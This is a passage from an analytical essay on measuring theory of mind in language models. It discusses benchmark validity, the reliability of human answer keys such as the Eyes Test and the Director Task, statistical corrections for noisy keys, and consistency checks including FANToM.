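Strong agreement between tests would not settle that question either. Psychologists often look for a common factor behind people's scores on different tests and treat it as an underlying ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) analyzed many language models' scores on a large set of general benchmarks and found that the common factor is largely a proxy for model size. Large models do better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can correlate strongly even if the tests have only difficulty in common. This is a further reason to doubt that Kosinski's correlation of 0.98 between two kinds of false-belief task reflects a single ability.

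Kearns proposes a statistical model that accounts for a language model's size separately and allows for errors in each benchmark. It predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method that estimates abilities from benchmark scores alone. Nobody can fully apply it to the leading models while their developers keep the sizes secret, and the thesis doesn't cover theory of mind.

### Writing down what a test is for

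In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) make the more modest proposal that every benchmark of social abilities come with a short document explaining how its makers define the ability, which parts of it the benchmark covers, how the tasks bring those parts out, and how to interpret the scores. They borrow the idea from Michael Kane, who held that validity is a property of the argument that leads from someone's answers to a score, from the score to performance on similar questions, and from there to behavior outside the test, rather than of the test itself.

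A card for a false-belief benchmark would have to state that the benchmark covers reasoning about beliefs but not about emotions, which many psychologists treat as a separate part of theory of mind. Readers would then know not to take a score of 95% as evidence that the model can comfort someone who is upset.

A card can't detect a shortcut. Even if *SimpleToM* had come with an excellent card, BERT would still have reached nearly 100% after training. But a card would have helped in the argument about the transparent bag. If Ullman had written down beforehand that his test covered the step from seeing to knowing, nobody could later have called that step an auxiliary demand. If he had left that step out, Pi and colleagues' result would have shown clearly that the test measured something else.

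### What would settle it

A better transparent-bag test would compare a model's answers across several questions and versions of the story. It could ask what Sam believes and what a photograph of the bag would show. The photograph question requires knowing about transparent plastic but nothing about minds. The test would also include the original story, with the opaque bag, and a version that never mentions Sam reading the label. The pattern of answers would narrow down why the model passes or fails.

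| Pattern across many new stories | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Wrong about the photograph and about Sam | The model doesn't understand transparency. |
| Right about the photograph, wrong about Sam | It doesn't connect what she can see with what she believes. |
| Right about Sam only when the story doesn't mention her reading the label | The emphasis on the label misleads it. |
| Right about the transparent bag, wrong about the opaque one | It reports the contents and ignores Sam. |
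| Right about everything | It tracks what Sam can see, or has found a shortcut that nobody has thought of. |

To make the last explanation in the table less likely, researchers would need to show that a small model trained on similar stories does badly, and that the large model also does well in a quite different setting, such as the Director Task, that involves the same inference from what someone sees to what they know. They would also need to give people the same questions, since failing only where most people fail isn't evidence that a model lacks an ability people have. And they would need to use a model that its developers can't change between experiments.

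## Do adult humans supply a reliable answer key?

When people also fail a question, a model's failure on it reveals little about the model. If most adults reject the answer in the key, either they are wrong or the key is, and how to tell which depends on the kind of question.

Suppose Maya leaves her passport in a drawer and goes out, and her brother then moves it to a suitcase. Where will she look for it? It follows from the story that she will look in the drawer, so adult agreement is only a check on that answer. If three adults in ten answer "the suitcase", they have probably lost track of the story, and anyone can show them the line where Maya goes out. Many wrong answers might mean that the story is confusing, but they would not make "the suitcase" correct.

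Now suppose Ben tells Omar, "Your new haircut makes you look twelve." Omar laughs and asks what's for lunch. No line in the story settles whether he was hurt, and nobody can ask him, because he is fictional. If seven in ten adults think he was hurt, their agreement is the only standard there is, and nobody could show the other three that they are wrong.

Some questions fall in between. In Birch and Bloom's curse-of-knowledge task, a girl puts her violin in a blue container, and her sister then moves it to another container and rearranges them all. The logical answer is that the girl will look in the blue one. But Yongsatianchot, who repeated the task with language models in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop volume of Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), reports that adults gave this answer a probability of only 59–71%. Some of them may have made a mistake, but others may have reasonably thought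 that a girl who always finds her violin at the left end of the row might reach for the left end.

### Adults who ignore what others can't see

An adult who understands false belief may still fail to use that understanding. The best-known evidence comes from Keysar, Lin and Barr's *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (2003). A participant sat across a grid of objects from a "director", who worked for the experimenters and couldn't see some of the objects. The director asked her to move "the tape". Both could see a cassette tape. The participant also knew that a bag in a slot hidden from the director held a roll of sticky tape. The director didn't know this, so he had to mean the cassette.

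Hawkins and Goodman (2016) report in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* that participants went for the hidden object in 30% of cases where the word used, such as "tape", could also describe it. Given four chances, 71% of participants did so at least once. None did when the hidden object was something like a battery, which nobody would call tape.

Hawkins and Goodman suspected that the director's wording was partly to blame. They repeated the experiment online, first with the original wording (14 pairs of people, after exclusions) and then with directors who chose their own words (28 pairs). *The division of labor in communication* (2018) made the same comparison with 116 pairs.

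| Study | Director's wording | Critical cases in which the listener chose the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar and colleagues | Scripted | 30% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Scripted | 43% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Free | 24% |
| *The division of labor in communication* | Scripted | 51% |
| *The division of labor in communication* | Free | 20% |

Directors who know that some objects are hidden from them tend to be precise. They asked for "the stuffed panda bear", for example, when "the stuffed animal" would have been enough. A listener who expects this precision will take "the tape" to mean the object that best fits the word, which was often the hidden one. Many of the listeners' errors may therefore have come from a reasonable belief about how speakers behave, and forming such a belief uses theory of mind.

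This explains the difference between scripted and free wording well, but even with free wording, adults still chose an object the director couldn't know about in a fifth to a quarter of cases. Two confusing pairs, one of hairbrushes and one of erasers, caused many of the errors in Hawkins and Goodman's version, and without them the rate fell from 24% to 10%. Errors also fell with practice in the 2018 study, from 43% on the first critical case to 30% on the fourth, and Samuel and Cole (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, mention earlier evidence that practice at taking other viewpoints reduces the bias. The basic finding seems solid. Besides these repeats, FORRT's *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, an online record of replications, lists a successful one from 2023.

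These results don't show that adults would write a bad key. Hawkins and Goodman's participants had to pass a quiz on which objects the director couldn't see before they began, yet they could still act as if they had forgotten the answers. Keysar's result therefore mainly casts doubt on human baselines for tests of action, such as the Director Task that Zhang and colleagues gave to models. Even so, 75% of listeners chose the wrong eraser with the scripted wording, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong key for that item.

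There is less evidence that adults are biased when they deliberately work out what someone believes. Birch and Bloom's adults rated the violin's true location 11 percentage points more likely when they knew the violin was there. But *Rethinking Egocentric Bias* (O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs, 2023) reports that two other teams failed to reproduce this curse of knowledge in several large experiments. It also reports three new experiments that tracked the computer mouse while adults answered where a woman thought her keys were. If the adults' own knowledge had interfered, the mouse should have drifted toward the keys' real location on its way to the answer, but the experiments found no such drift.

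If the bias hardly exists, it means little that GPT-5 didn't show it on the violin task. But GPT-5 still gave the blue container about 100%, 29 to 41 points more than the adults did, perhaps because it didn't account for the chance that the girl would go to the usual spot. When Yongsatianchot asked it how people would answer, it predicted 80–85%, which was closer to the adults' figure but still too high.

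### The Eyes Test

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, respondents see 36 black-and-white photographs of people's eyes, without even a story to consult, and choose one of four words for what each person is thinking or feeling. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 1,500 studies have used the test.

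The test's creators took the photographs from magazines and chose the correct words themselves. *It’s past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article in The Transmitter, reports that they then showed each item to eight judges and kept it if at least five chose the intended word and no more than two chose the same wrong one. Otherwise they changed the options and tried again with new judges. They then gave 40 items to 225 people in Britain and kept the 36 for which at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. An item could therefore enter the test even if half of the respondents disagreed with its key.

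The agreement also depended heavily on the list of options. People choose the keyed word from the list about 70% of the time. When researchers finally asked people in 2019 to describe the photographs in their own words, fewer than 10% of the answers were similar in meaning to the keyed word. Some drop was inevitable, because free answers always vary more than choices from a list. But differences in wording alone don't explain why only 40% of the answers matched the key on whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral.

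One photograph shows how this can happen. People who rated it without seeing any options thought, on average, that the expression was positive. The test's options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the keyed answer is "distrustful". Many respondents probably choose it because the others seem to fit even less well. Most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are also multiple-choice, so high human agreement on their items could mislead in the same way.

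Higgins and colleagues looked for a single ability behind the scores in nine existing sets of data, with between 558 and 9,267 people in each. A statistical model with one common factor didn't fit any of them well, and neither did one with separate factors for positive, negative and neutral items. (None of the nine samples was clinical, and The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, notes that the study did not include autistic participants.)

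*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) used the Eyes Test because ordinary adults rarely get everything right and because its scores correlate with those on a test about a short story (r = 0.49). The two tests therefore share about a quarter of their variation, so the Eyes Test probably measures something real. But the study also reports that Eyes Test scores are strongly related to vocabulary, which could explain much of the overlap.

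Like the Eyes Test, many theory of mind measures have little evidence behind them. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 220 measures of children's theory of mind, in which only 20.2% came with any information about validity or reliability. They add that benchmark developers often put the details of how they trained and checked their annotators in an appendix, or leave them out.

### Which adults?

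An answer key based on agreement may be valid only for the people who agreed. Higgins and colleagues describe a Chinese study of the Eyes Test in which over 60% of participants chose a "wrong" word for one photograph and under 30% chose the keyed one, and the researchers changed the key. In *An evaluation of the reading the mind in the eyes test's psychometric properties*, Van Staden and Callaghan (2021) tested the English version at a South African university. They point out that nearly all the faces are White and that people from non-Western cultures score differently.

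Both examples involve reading faces. They suggest that the majority answer to a question such as whether Omar was hurt could differ between Beijing and Cape Town, in which case a benchmark with one answer key would mark one city's majority answer wrong. They give no reason to think that adults anywhere disagree about Maya's passport.

A similar dispute concerns autism. Since 1985, when most of the autistic children in Baron-Cohen and colleagues' study failed the Sally-Anne test, psychologists have often treated low scores by autistic people as a sign that a test works. The 2001 study that introduced the current Eyes Test, for example, found lower average scores among 15 autistic participants. The Transmitter article calls this reasoning circular, because researchers trust the test on the grounds that autistic people do badly on it, and believe autistic people lack theory of mind partly on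 the basis of those same scores. Some autistic people find eye contact very uncomfortable, which might also explain low scores.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) reject the general claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They list well-known findings that later researchers failed to replicate, and cases in which theory-of-mind tasks did not correlate with one another or predict autistic traits, social interaction or empathy. The failed replications are the better argument, since noisy tests would correlate poorly with one another even if the claim were true.

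Their criticism is a bigger problem for judgment questions than for the Sally-Anne test. The autistic children in 1985 gave answers that conflicted with the story, whatever the reason. But suppose an autistic respondent thinks that Ben was only being honest about the haircut, and most non-autistic adults think he was being unkind. If Ben were a real autistic man, the autistic respondent might well be right. In 2012 Damian Milton gave the name "double empathy problem" to this mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people. If only non-autistic adults write the answer key, every such misunderstanding is scored as the autistic respondent's error.

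Human baselines for language-model benchmarks usually come from a small and narrow group of adults. ToMBench's came from 20 graduate students. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a baseline can go wrong. Three crowd workers answered 900 four-option questions about what a speaker in a conversation believed, wanted or felt. They scored between 24% and 32%, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 25% for guessing and 93–95% for GPT-5.

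Yadav and colleagues conclude that models outperform non-experts, whose concentration fades over long, specialized dialogues. The non-experts did no better than chance, which seems more likely to reflect poor English or lack of effort than poor theory of mind. All of them had scored at least 80% on a similar screening task, but they came from Baidu's crowdsourcing platform in China, and the conversations are in English.

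### When adults split 60 to 40

Suppose sixty out of a hundred adults think Omar was hurt and forty think he wasn't. A majority vote produces an answer key that lists only "hurt" and omits the disagreement. The table shows how three models would do under three scoring methods.

| Probability the model gives to "hurt" | Marks under a majority key | Chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen adult | Distance from the adults' split |
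|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 40 points |
| 60% | 1 | 52% | 0 points |
| 0% | 0 | 40% | 60 points |

The majority key can't distinguish the first two models, since both favor "hurt". The third column favors the first model, even though it gives a certain answer to a question that divides people. Only the distance in the last column favors the second model, whose answer reflects the disagreement among adults. To test whether a model understands how people would react, researchers should use that distance or a similar measure.

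A small panel may not even identify the majority answer. If the population splits 60 to 40, a panel of five people will favor the minority answer 32% of the time. With 21 people this falls to 17%, and with 101 to 2%.

The vote also doesn't show why people disagreed. They may all have been unsure, in which case a model that answers "I can't tell" deserves some credit. Or two groups may each have been quite certain because they grew up with different ideas about teasing. Researchers could find out by asking people how confident they are and having them answer the same question again a month later.

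Close splits are common. The SUITE benchmark paper, in Alon and colleagues' volume, cites a 2025 study by Lance Ying and colleagues in which 26% of benchmark items drew less than 50% agreement from people, which is less agreement than a 60 to 40 split.

### Asking the person

Research on empathic accuracy uses a person's own report as the key, because the person may know what they felt, while observers have to guess. In the method William Ickes and his colleagues developed, researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other person watches the same moments and guesses what the first one wrote, and judges rate how close the guesses are.

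Asking the person concerned answers a question like "was he hurt?" without relying on a vote among observers. This works only for real people, though, and they may forget how they felt or prefer not to admit that a joke about their hair upset them. Observers must also still judge whether "a bit stung" matches "offended", but that is much easier than inferring what someone felt.

In Alon and colleagues' volume, Zaman and Hale propose a study with a simpler answer key. People will debate civic issues with a partner, guess what the partner believes and state how confident they are. The researchers will compare the guesses with the positions the partner stated, so no judge has to interpret anyone's feelings. However, the human partners will follow scripts, so the key may contain positions that nobody holds.

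### Waiting to see what happens

DialToM also takes some of its answers from events. Its conversations are real ones, in which counselors talk to clients, helpers support people in distress, or one person asks another to give to charity. For each excerpt there is a profile of one speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other speaker. The model reads only the profile and has to pick out how the conversation really continued from four options. (Yadav and colleagues call this functional theory of mind, but Riemer and colleagues would call it literal, since the model only makes a prediction.)

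Yadav and colleagues could take the correct answers from the transcript, which shows what was said next, but they kept only the items on which the combined judgment of 22 professional verifiers supported the real continuation. This left 136 of 400 counseling items. The filter removes many bad questions, but it also removes the cases in which someone did something that observers didn't expect, which are the cases where a record of events could have shown that the observers were wrong.

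Most models scored below chance (about 25%) on what was left. GPT-5 scored 15–17%, depending on the type of conversation, and GPT-4.1 scored 6–13%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 80–87%. Yadav and colleagues infer that most models can identify mental states but can't use them to predict behavior. However, a model that couldn't predict behavior at all would score near chance, so something must have drawn these models toward the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote both the profiles and the wrong options, so the wrong options may match the profiles better than real speech does. When the wrong options came from other real conversations instead, GPT-5 scored 62–95%.

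To show that the questions have clear answers, Yadav and colleagues gave 20 of the counseling items to a professional counselor, who got all of them right. A co-author with experience assessing such conversations got 80%. This is good evidence that an expert can solve the items, but the sample was small and came entirely from the third of items that had passed the check.

Even a perfect record is limited as an answer key. Suppose a client who is torn about giving up smoking would promise to try 60% of the time and change the subject 40% of the time. The transcript records only one of these responses. A model that understood her completely would predict the promise, and on clients like her it would be right only 60% of the time.

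### A key for each person

SUITE tests whether a model can predict the judgments of a particular person rather than people in general. Zhenze Mo and colleagues built it from "Am I The Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. They chose 38 frequent commenters, who averaged more than 6,000 words of comments each. The model reads one commenter's past comments and a new quarrel, then predicts whom that commenter blamed, which facts the commenter relied on and which principle lay behind the judgment. Each commenter has a separate answer key, so if adults split 60 to 40 about a quarrel, neither side is counted as wrong.

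The 227 questions work as a test only if a commenter's history helps to answer them. To check this, Mo and colleagues also ran the models with no history and with someone else's.

| Model | Right person's history | No history | Another person's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash | 55.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.1% | 48.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 53.3% | 40.1% | 53.7% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that individual histories help. But it is more informative to compare results using a person's own history with results using someone else's. On that comparison, the two Qwen models gained only three or four points, or between seven and ten questions, and LLaMA gained nothing. LLaMA's scores on all three types of question were identical with the right and the wrong history, yet its overall scores differ slightly, so at least one of these figures is probably a mistake. The models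 may have learned from the comments how people on the forum usually argue, and little about the individual.

The answer key also has weaknesses. Commenters stated whom they blamed, but two annotators, women aged 22 and 25, decided which principle lay behind each judgment. The annotators agreed on 106 of 112 items in a check, so the labels are consistent, but the commenters never confirmed them. Mo and colleagues also acknowledge that some people reason differently from one topic to the next. Even a long history may not predict such a person's next answer.

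### Correcting a noisy key

Good arguments support using adults' answers as the standard. On most false-belief questions, adults agree almost completely, and the story supports their answer. Taking the majority answer also removes most individual mistakes. If each of 21 adults has an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time.

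Researchers can do better than a simple vote. Yadav and colleagues used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates how reliable each annotator is from how their answers compare with everyone else's, and then gives the reliable ones more weight. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first thinks a character is lying, and the other two think he isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that he is lying are:

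(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 8.4 to 1

The method would key the item as "lying", with a probability of 89%, although the vote went the other way.

If we know how often a key is wrong, we can also correct a model's score. If the key is wrong on 5% of two-option questions, a model that is actually right 90% of the time will score 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The second term counts the questions that the model and the key both get wrong, which are marked correct because their answers match. Solving the same equation for the model's true accuracy turns the 86% score back into 90%.

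The weakest point of the defense is that both corrections assume mistakes are independent. If most annotators share a misreading, Dawid and Skene's method will rate the annotators who read the item correctly as unreliable. A language model trained on human writing may well share the misreading too, and its score will then be too high. For Omar's haircut, there may be no true answer to recover, but the method will still produce one.

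The defense therefore works for questions like the one about Maya's passport. For questions like the one about Omar, we need to know how often a majority of observers is right about a real person, which researchers could measure with the empathic accuracy method. They could film several hundred awkward moments between real people, including autistic people and people from several countries, and collect a private report from each person soon afterward. Large groups of observers from the same populations would then judge the clips, first in their own words and later from a list of options.

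If the majority's answer matched the person's report in 90% of cases, benchmark developers could reasonably use majority keys for similar fictional stories. If it matched in 60%, a model that disagreed with the key would often be at least as close to the truth as the adults. Observers might also do well with people from their own country and badly with everyone else, in which case each benchmark would need to specify whose judgments its key represents.

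## What coherence can and cannot show without correct answers

Nobody can find out whether Ben's remark about the haircut hurt Omar. But if a model says that Omar was hurt and later, in a new chat, that he didn't mind at all, we can see that the two answers conflict without surveying a hundred adults. We can mostly work out by arithmetic how much such a conflict proves and how little its absence proves.

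### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of yes/no questions, and the two questions in each pair have the same correct answer. If the model contradicts itself on 30 pairs, exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. We know this without an answer key, but we don't know which answer is wrong. In each of the other 70 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which. So between 30 and 170 of the 200 answers are wrong, and the model's accuracy is between 15% and 85%. If the model had never contradicted itself, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

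In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this principle to test models whose answers people can't verify. They look for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. For example, a football team can't be more likely to win a tournament than to survive its group stage. If a model gives the team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, we know before the tournament starts that the model has made a mistake.

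One of the systems they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, so no human can reliably check its evaluation of a position. But when a player has only one legal move, the positions before and after that move must be equally good. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of 400,000 such cases. In a few positions, its evaluation also changed drastically when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, which should make no difference.

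These are real errors, but nobody would conclude from them that Leela can't play chess. A few contradictions don't show that a model lacks theory of mind either. We need to know how common the contradictions are and whether they are more than random variation. In one forecasting test, Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the serious conflicts between reworded versions.

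The proof that an answer is wrong assumes that a right answer exists. That is safe to assume for chess positions and football tournaments, but not for questions about Omar, who is fictional. If a model reads the story differently on two occasions, neither reading is false. The conflict shows only that the two answers don't belong to a single account of Omar.

Forcing a model to choose one answer can produce conflicting answers even when its probability estimate stays the same. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to Omar being hurt, and it answers "hurt" 60% of the time. Two separate answers will then conflict 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If we asked for a probability instead, it could answer "60%" every time.

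### Coherence and correspondence

Psychologists who study human judgment have argued about similar standards for decades. Kenneth Hammond distinguished between coherence and correspondence as criteria of rationality, as Polonioli (2015) explains in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*. Judgments are coherent if they fit together and obey the rules of logic and probability, and they have correspondence if they match the world. Suppose a woman in the Sahara gives rain a 90% chance every morning and a dry day 10%. Her forecasts are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%, but they are inaccurate because it rarely rains there.

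Hammond thought that the choice of criterion greatly affected how competent people seemed. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people judge from short descriptions whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer. Bayes' rule requires them to take account of the proportions of lawyers and engineers in the group, but these made little difference to their answers, so they did badly by the standard of coherence. Adam Goodie and Edmund Fantino later had people learn such proportions by making predictions and seeing the results. They pointed out that ignoring the proportions can be sensible if the proportions keep changing. A habit that breaks Bayes' rule in a word problem may therefore do little harm elsewhere.

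The distinction between coherence and correspondence applies imperfectly to theory-of-mind tests. The checks that Muchovej and colleagues ran on GPT-4o's predictions and inferences measure coherence, while comparing answers with a real person's actions measures correspondence. A majority vote about Omar is harder to classify because there is no fact for it to match.

Correspondence to the facts is a stricter standard than coherence. True answers must be coherent, because facts don't contradict one another, but answers can be coherent and still false, as Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022) note in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*.

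### Two readers who would fool the checks

Imagine two people taking the tests about Jason and the fruit. Iris always swaps likes and dislikes. If she reads that Jason likes only apples, she expects him to go after oranges, and if she sees him go after oranges, she concludes that he likes apples. If she reads that he likes both fruits, she thinks he wants neither and predicts that he will open the near box, since he has no reason to walk to the other one. Hugo predicts that Jason will open the near box whatever Jason believes or wants.

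The table shows how they would do on the main checks, assuming that each of them sticks to one view of people throughout.

| Check | Iris | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions agree with the human-like formula | 70% | 85% |
| Predictions are the same for fruit and films | 100% | 100% |
| Inferred belief produces Jason's action | 83% | 50% |
| Inferred desire produces his action | 72% | 50% |
| Inferred belief and desire together produce it | 100% | 50% |

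Only the first row uses an outside standard. Jason's beliefs and desires can combine in 27 ways, and under the formula he should go to the far basket in four of them. Iris sends him there in four different ones, so she disagrees with the formula in eight cases and agrees in 19. Hugo is wrong only in the four where Jason should go to the far basket. By this standard, Hugo scores higher by ignoring Jason's mind than Iris does by thinking carefully about it and getting it backward.

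Iris's scores in the last three rows are the same as those of a person following the human-like formula. Neither can reach 100% on beliefs or desires alone, because some of those questions have no good answer. Iris appears to have the single causal model that Muchovej and colleagues require.

Hugo gets only 50% because half of the questions require him to explain a walk to the basket, which he never predicts, whatever the belief or desire. The check detects this only because the researchers used both actions equally often. If Jason had walked to the basket only as often as the formula predicts, Hugo would have passed 85% of the time.

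He does better on the stricter check, which uses Bayes' rule. Suppose he gives every man a 10% chance of walking to the basket, whatever the man's tastes. Seeing a man walk there then gives him no information about that man's tastes. If he answers that all tastes are still equally likely, his inferences fit his predictions perfectly. The researchers' correlation could not show this, because a correlation can't be calculated for answers that never vary.

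A forecaster can also pass coherence checks without giving any information about the future. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance passes three of the four checks that Fluri and colleagues used for forecasts. His probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rewording a question never changes his answer, and his conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

To catch Hugo, a test needs pairs of questions that should have different answers. Sahu and colleagues did something similar when they tested models on general knowledge. Some smaller models said "yes" to nearly everything, which made them look better informed than larger ones until the researchers paired each true statement with a false one. For Hugo, we could put oranges in the box and apples in the basket, then describe two men with the same beliefs and opposite tastes in fruit. The two should go to different containers.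 We needn't specify who goes where, but we do have to assume that tastes affect where they go, which is a small claim about people.

A test that checks only the relations among answers can't tell Iris from a normal adult, because exchanging "likes" and "dislikes" throughout her answers leaves all those relations the same. One outside fact would be enough to tell them apart, such as a man who likes apples walking over to get some. This is a good argument for including a few dozen questions with undisputed answers in any coherence test.

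Iris would also be more useful than Hugo once we had caught her. We could reverse her answers about people's tastes and get good ones, but we couldn't learn what anybody wants from Hugo's answers, whatever we did to them.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Reporting a consistency score gives a company a reason to train its models to raise that score. Sahu and colleagues note that many earlier studies had already improved scores on their own consistency measures by training models on them. If the company rewarded only agreement, the easiest model to produce would be Hugo.

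Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this with prompts. They told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write the opposite of each forecasting question and then answer both questions together. The table shows how often the models seriously violated each rule.

| Rule | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 11% | 3% | 53% | 37% |
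| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 13% | 17% | 31% | 41% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 59% | 69% | 69% | 51% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both improved on the rule the prompt was about but got worse at handling reworded questions. On Bayes' rule, GPT-3.5 improved and GPT-4 got worse, but that rule had only 51 sets of questions, so GPT-4's change amounts to about five sets. Fluri and colleagues call the result a small bit of evidence that improving one kind of consistency needn't improve the others, which seems right. The result also comes from prompting, and training the models might do more.

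Training for consistency wouldn't necessarily spoil the measure. A model that practiced matching its explanations to its predictions might develop a single causal model of people, which is what the test is meant to detect. Or it might learn a trick that works only in the kinds of situation it practiced, such as choosing fruit or films. Researchers could find out which by keeping some kinds of checks and situations secret. A model that had learned only the trick should do no better than before on secret stories about jealousy, for example.

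Coherence tests are in one respect harder to cheat than ordinary benchmarks, because they have no answer key that a model could memorize after a leak. A script can also generate thousands of new pairs of matching questions.

### Six questions about one fact

*FANToM*, a 2023 benchmark, requires answers to be both correct and consistent. It consists of 256 conversations, written by an early OpenAI model, in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally about her new golden retriever. The benchmark has six types of question about that fact.

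| Type of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, in the model's own words | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know. |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with "a golden retriever" as the wrong option | She doesn't know. |
| Who can answer, list | Who knows the right answer to a question about the breed? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who can answer, yes/no | Does David know the right answer? | Yes |
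| Who has the information, list | The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

All six depend on who heard about the dog. For the joint score, a model gets credit for a fact only if it answers every question about that fact correctly. The researchers also calculated this score without the first type of question so that they could compare models with people. The last column of the next table uses that version. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers had trained the model on other conversations from the benchmark.

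| Respondent | Belief, two options | Who can answer, list | Who has the information, list | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023, reasoning first | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, October 2023, reasoning first | 74.7% | 40.4% | 46.4% | 14.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |

The paper's introduction reports that fine-tuning can lift a model above people on individual types of question, though not on the joint score. Its results don't support the claim about individual types. Flan-T5-XL came close to people on the two-option questions but was well behind on both kinds of list question. Another fine-tuned model, curie-001, scored about 92% on the yes/no questions, but the researchers didn't test people on those. It got at most 6% of the list questions right and no complete set of questions.

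A joint score is hard to interpret on its own because it mixes accuracy with consistency. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of six types of question. If its mistakes are independent, it will get all six right for 53% of facts (0.9⁶). If its mistakes all fall on the same facts, it will get all six right for 90%. If no two mistakes fall on the same fact, the figure is 40%. Chen and colleagues' stricter scoring of whole stories in ToMBench has the same problem.

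Joint scores can even rank a less consistent model above a more consistent one. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly, with independent mistakes, gets a joint score of 89%. A model that answers 85% correctly can never contradict itself and still get a joint score of 85%, if it gets every question wrong in the conversations it misunderstands and every question right in the rest. Researchers should therefore publish the score for each question type alongside the joint score, as *FANToM* does.

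We can use those separate scores to find some definite contradictions. Flan-T5-XL listed the right people as having the information for 75.0% of facts, but it got both the list and all the matching yes/no questions right for only 54.4%. So for about 21% of facts, it listed the right people but gave at least one yes/no answer that contradicted the list. When it got the list and all the yes/no questions right, it nearly always got the other question types right too, since its joint score was 53.7%.

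The researchers also measured consistency without using the answer key. In June 2023, when GPT-4 reasoned before answering, its list and yes/no answers about a given character agreed 73% of the time. It answered all six types of question correctly for 59% of characters. So it was sometimes consistent but wrong, like Iris.

### Would people pass?

The human scores in *FANToM* come from 11 computer science students, who together answered 32 sets of questions and got 28 (87.5%) completely right. With so few sets, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. If their mistakes on the three question types had been independent, we would expect them to get about 77% of the sets completely right (0.938 × 0.906 × 0.906). They did better than that, so their mistakes tended to fall on the same sets, apparently because people who misread a conversation stick to their misreading from one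 question to the next.

But the students had an easier test than the models. The researchers didn't ask them the yes/no questions, which seemed redundant after the lists, so nobody knows how many students would have contradicted their own lists, for example by listing Sally and later denying that she knew. Going by the number of questions in the benchmark, a model had to get about twelve answers right for each fact, and a person probably about four. The comparison of 87.5% with 53.7% therefore exaggerates the gap.

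Some probably would have, since the adults in Hawkins and Goodman's experiment didn't always act on knowledge they had just shown. The level people reach on the same questions under the same conditions would be a fairer pass mark than perfect coherence.

### Later results

Two later studies gave newer models the joint test on 64 of the conversations. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o got everything right for 11% of facts when it answered directly, and for 41% when it reasoned first. They then had it go through the conversation step by step, writing several guesses about a character's thoughts and giving more weight to those that best explained what the character did or said next. When it reasoned with these notes, it reached 55%.

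Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, gave models a different kind of notes. Another model, o3, read each conversation without seeing the questions and recorded what each person did and could observe at every step.

| Model | Reasoning first | Reasoning first, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 41.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.4% | 41.5% |
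| o3-mini | 5.7% | 17.0% |

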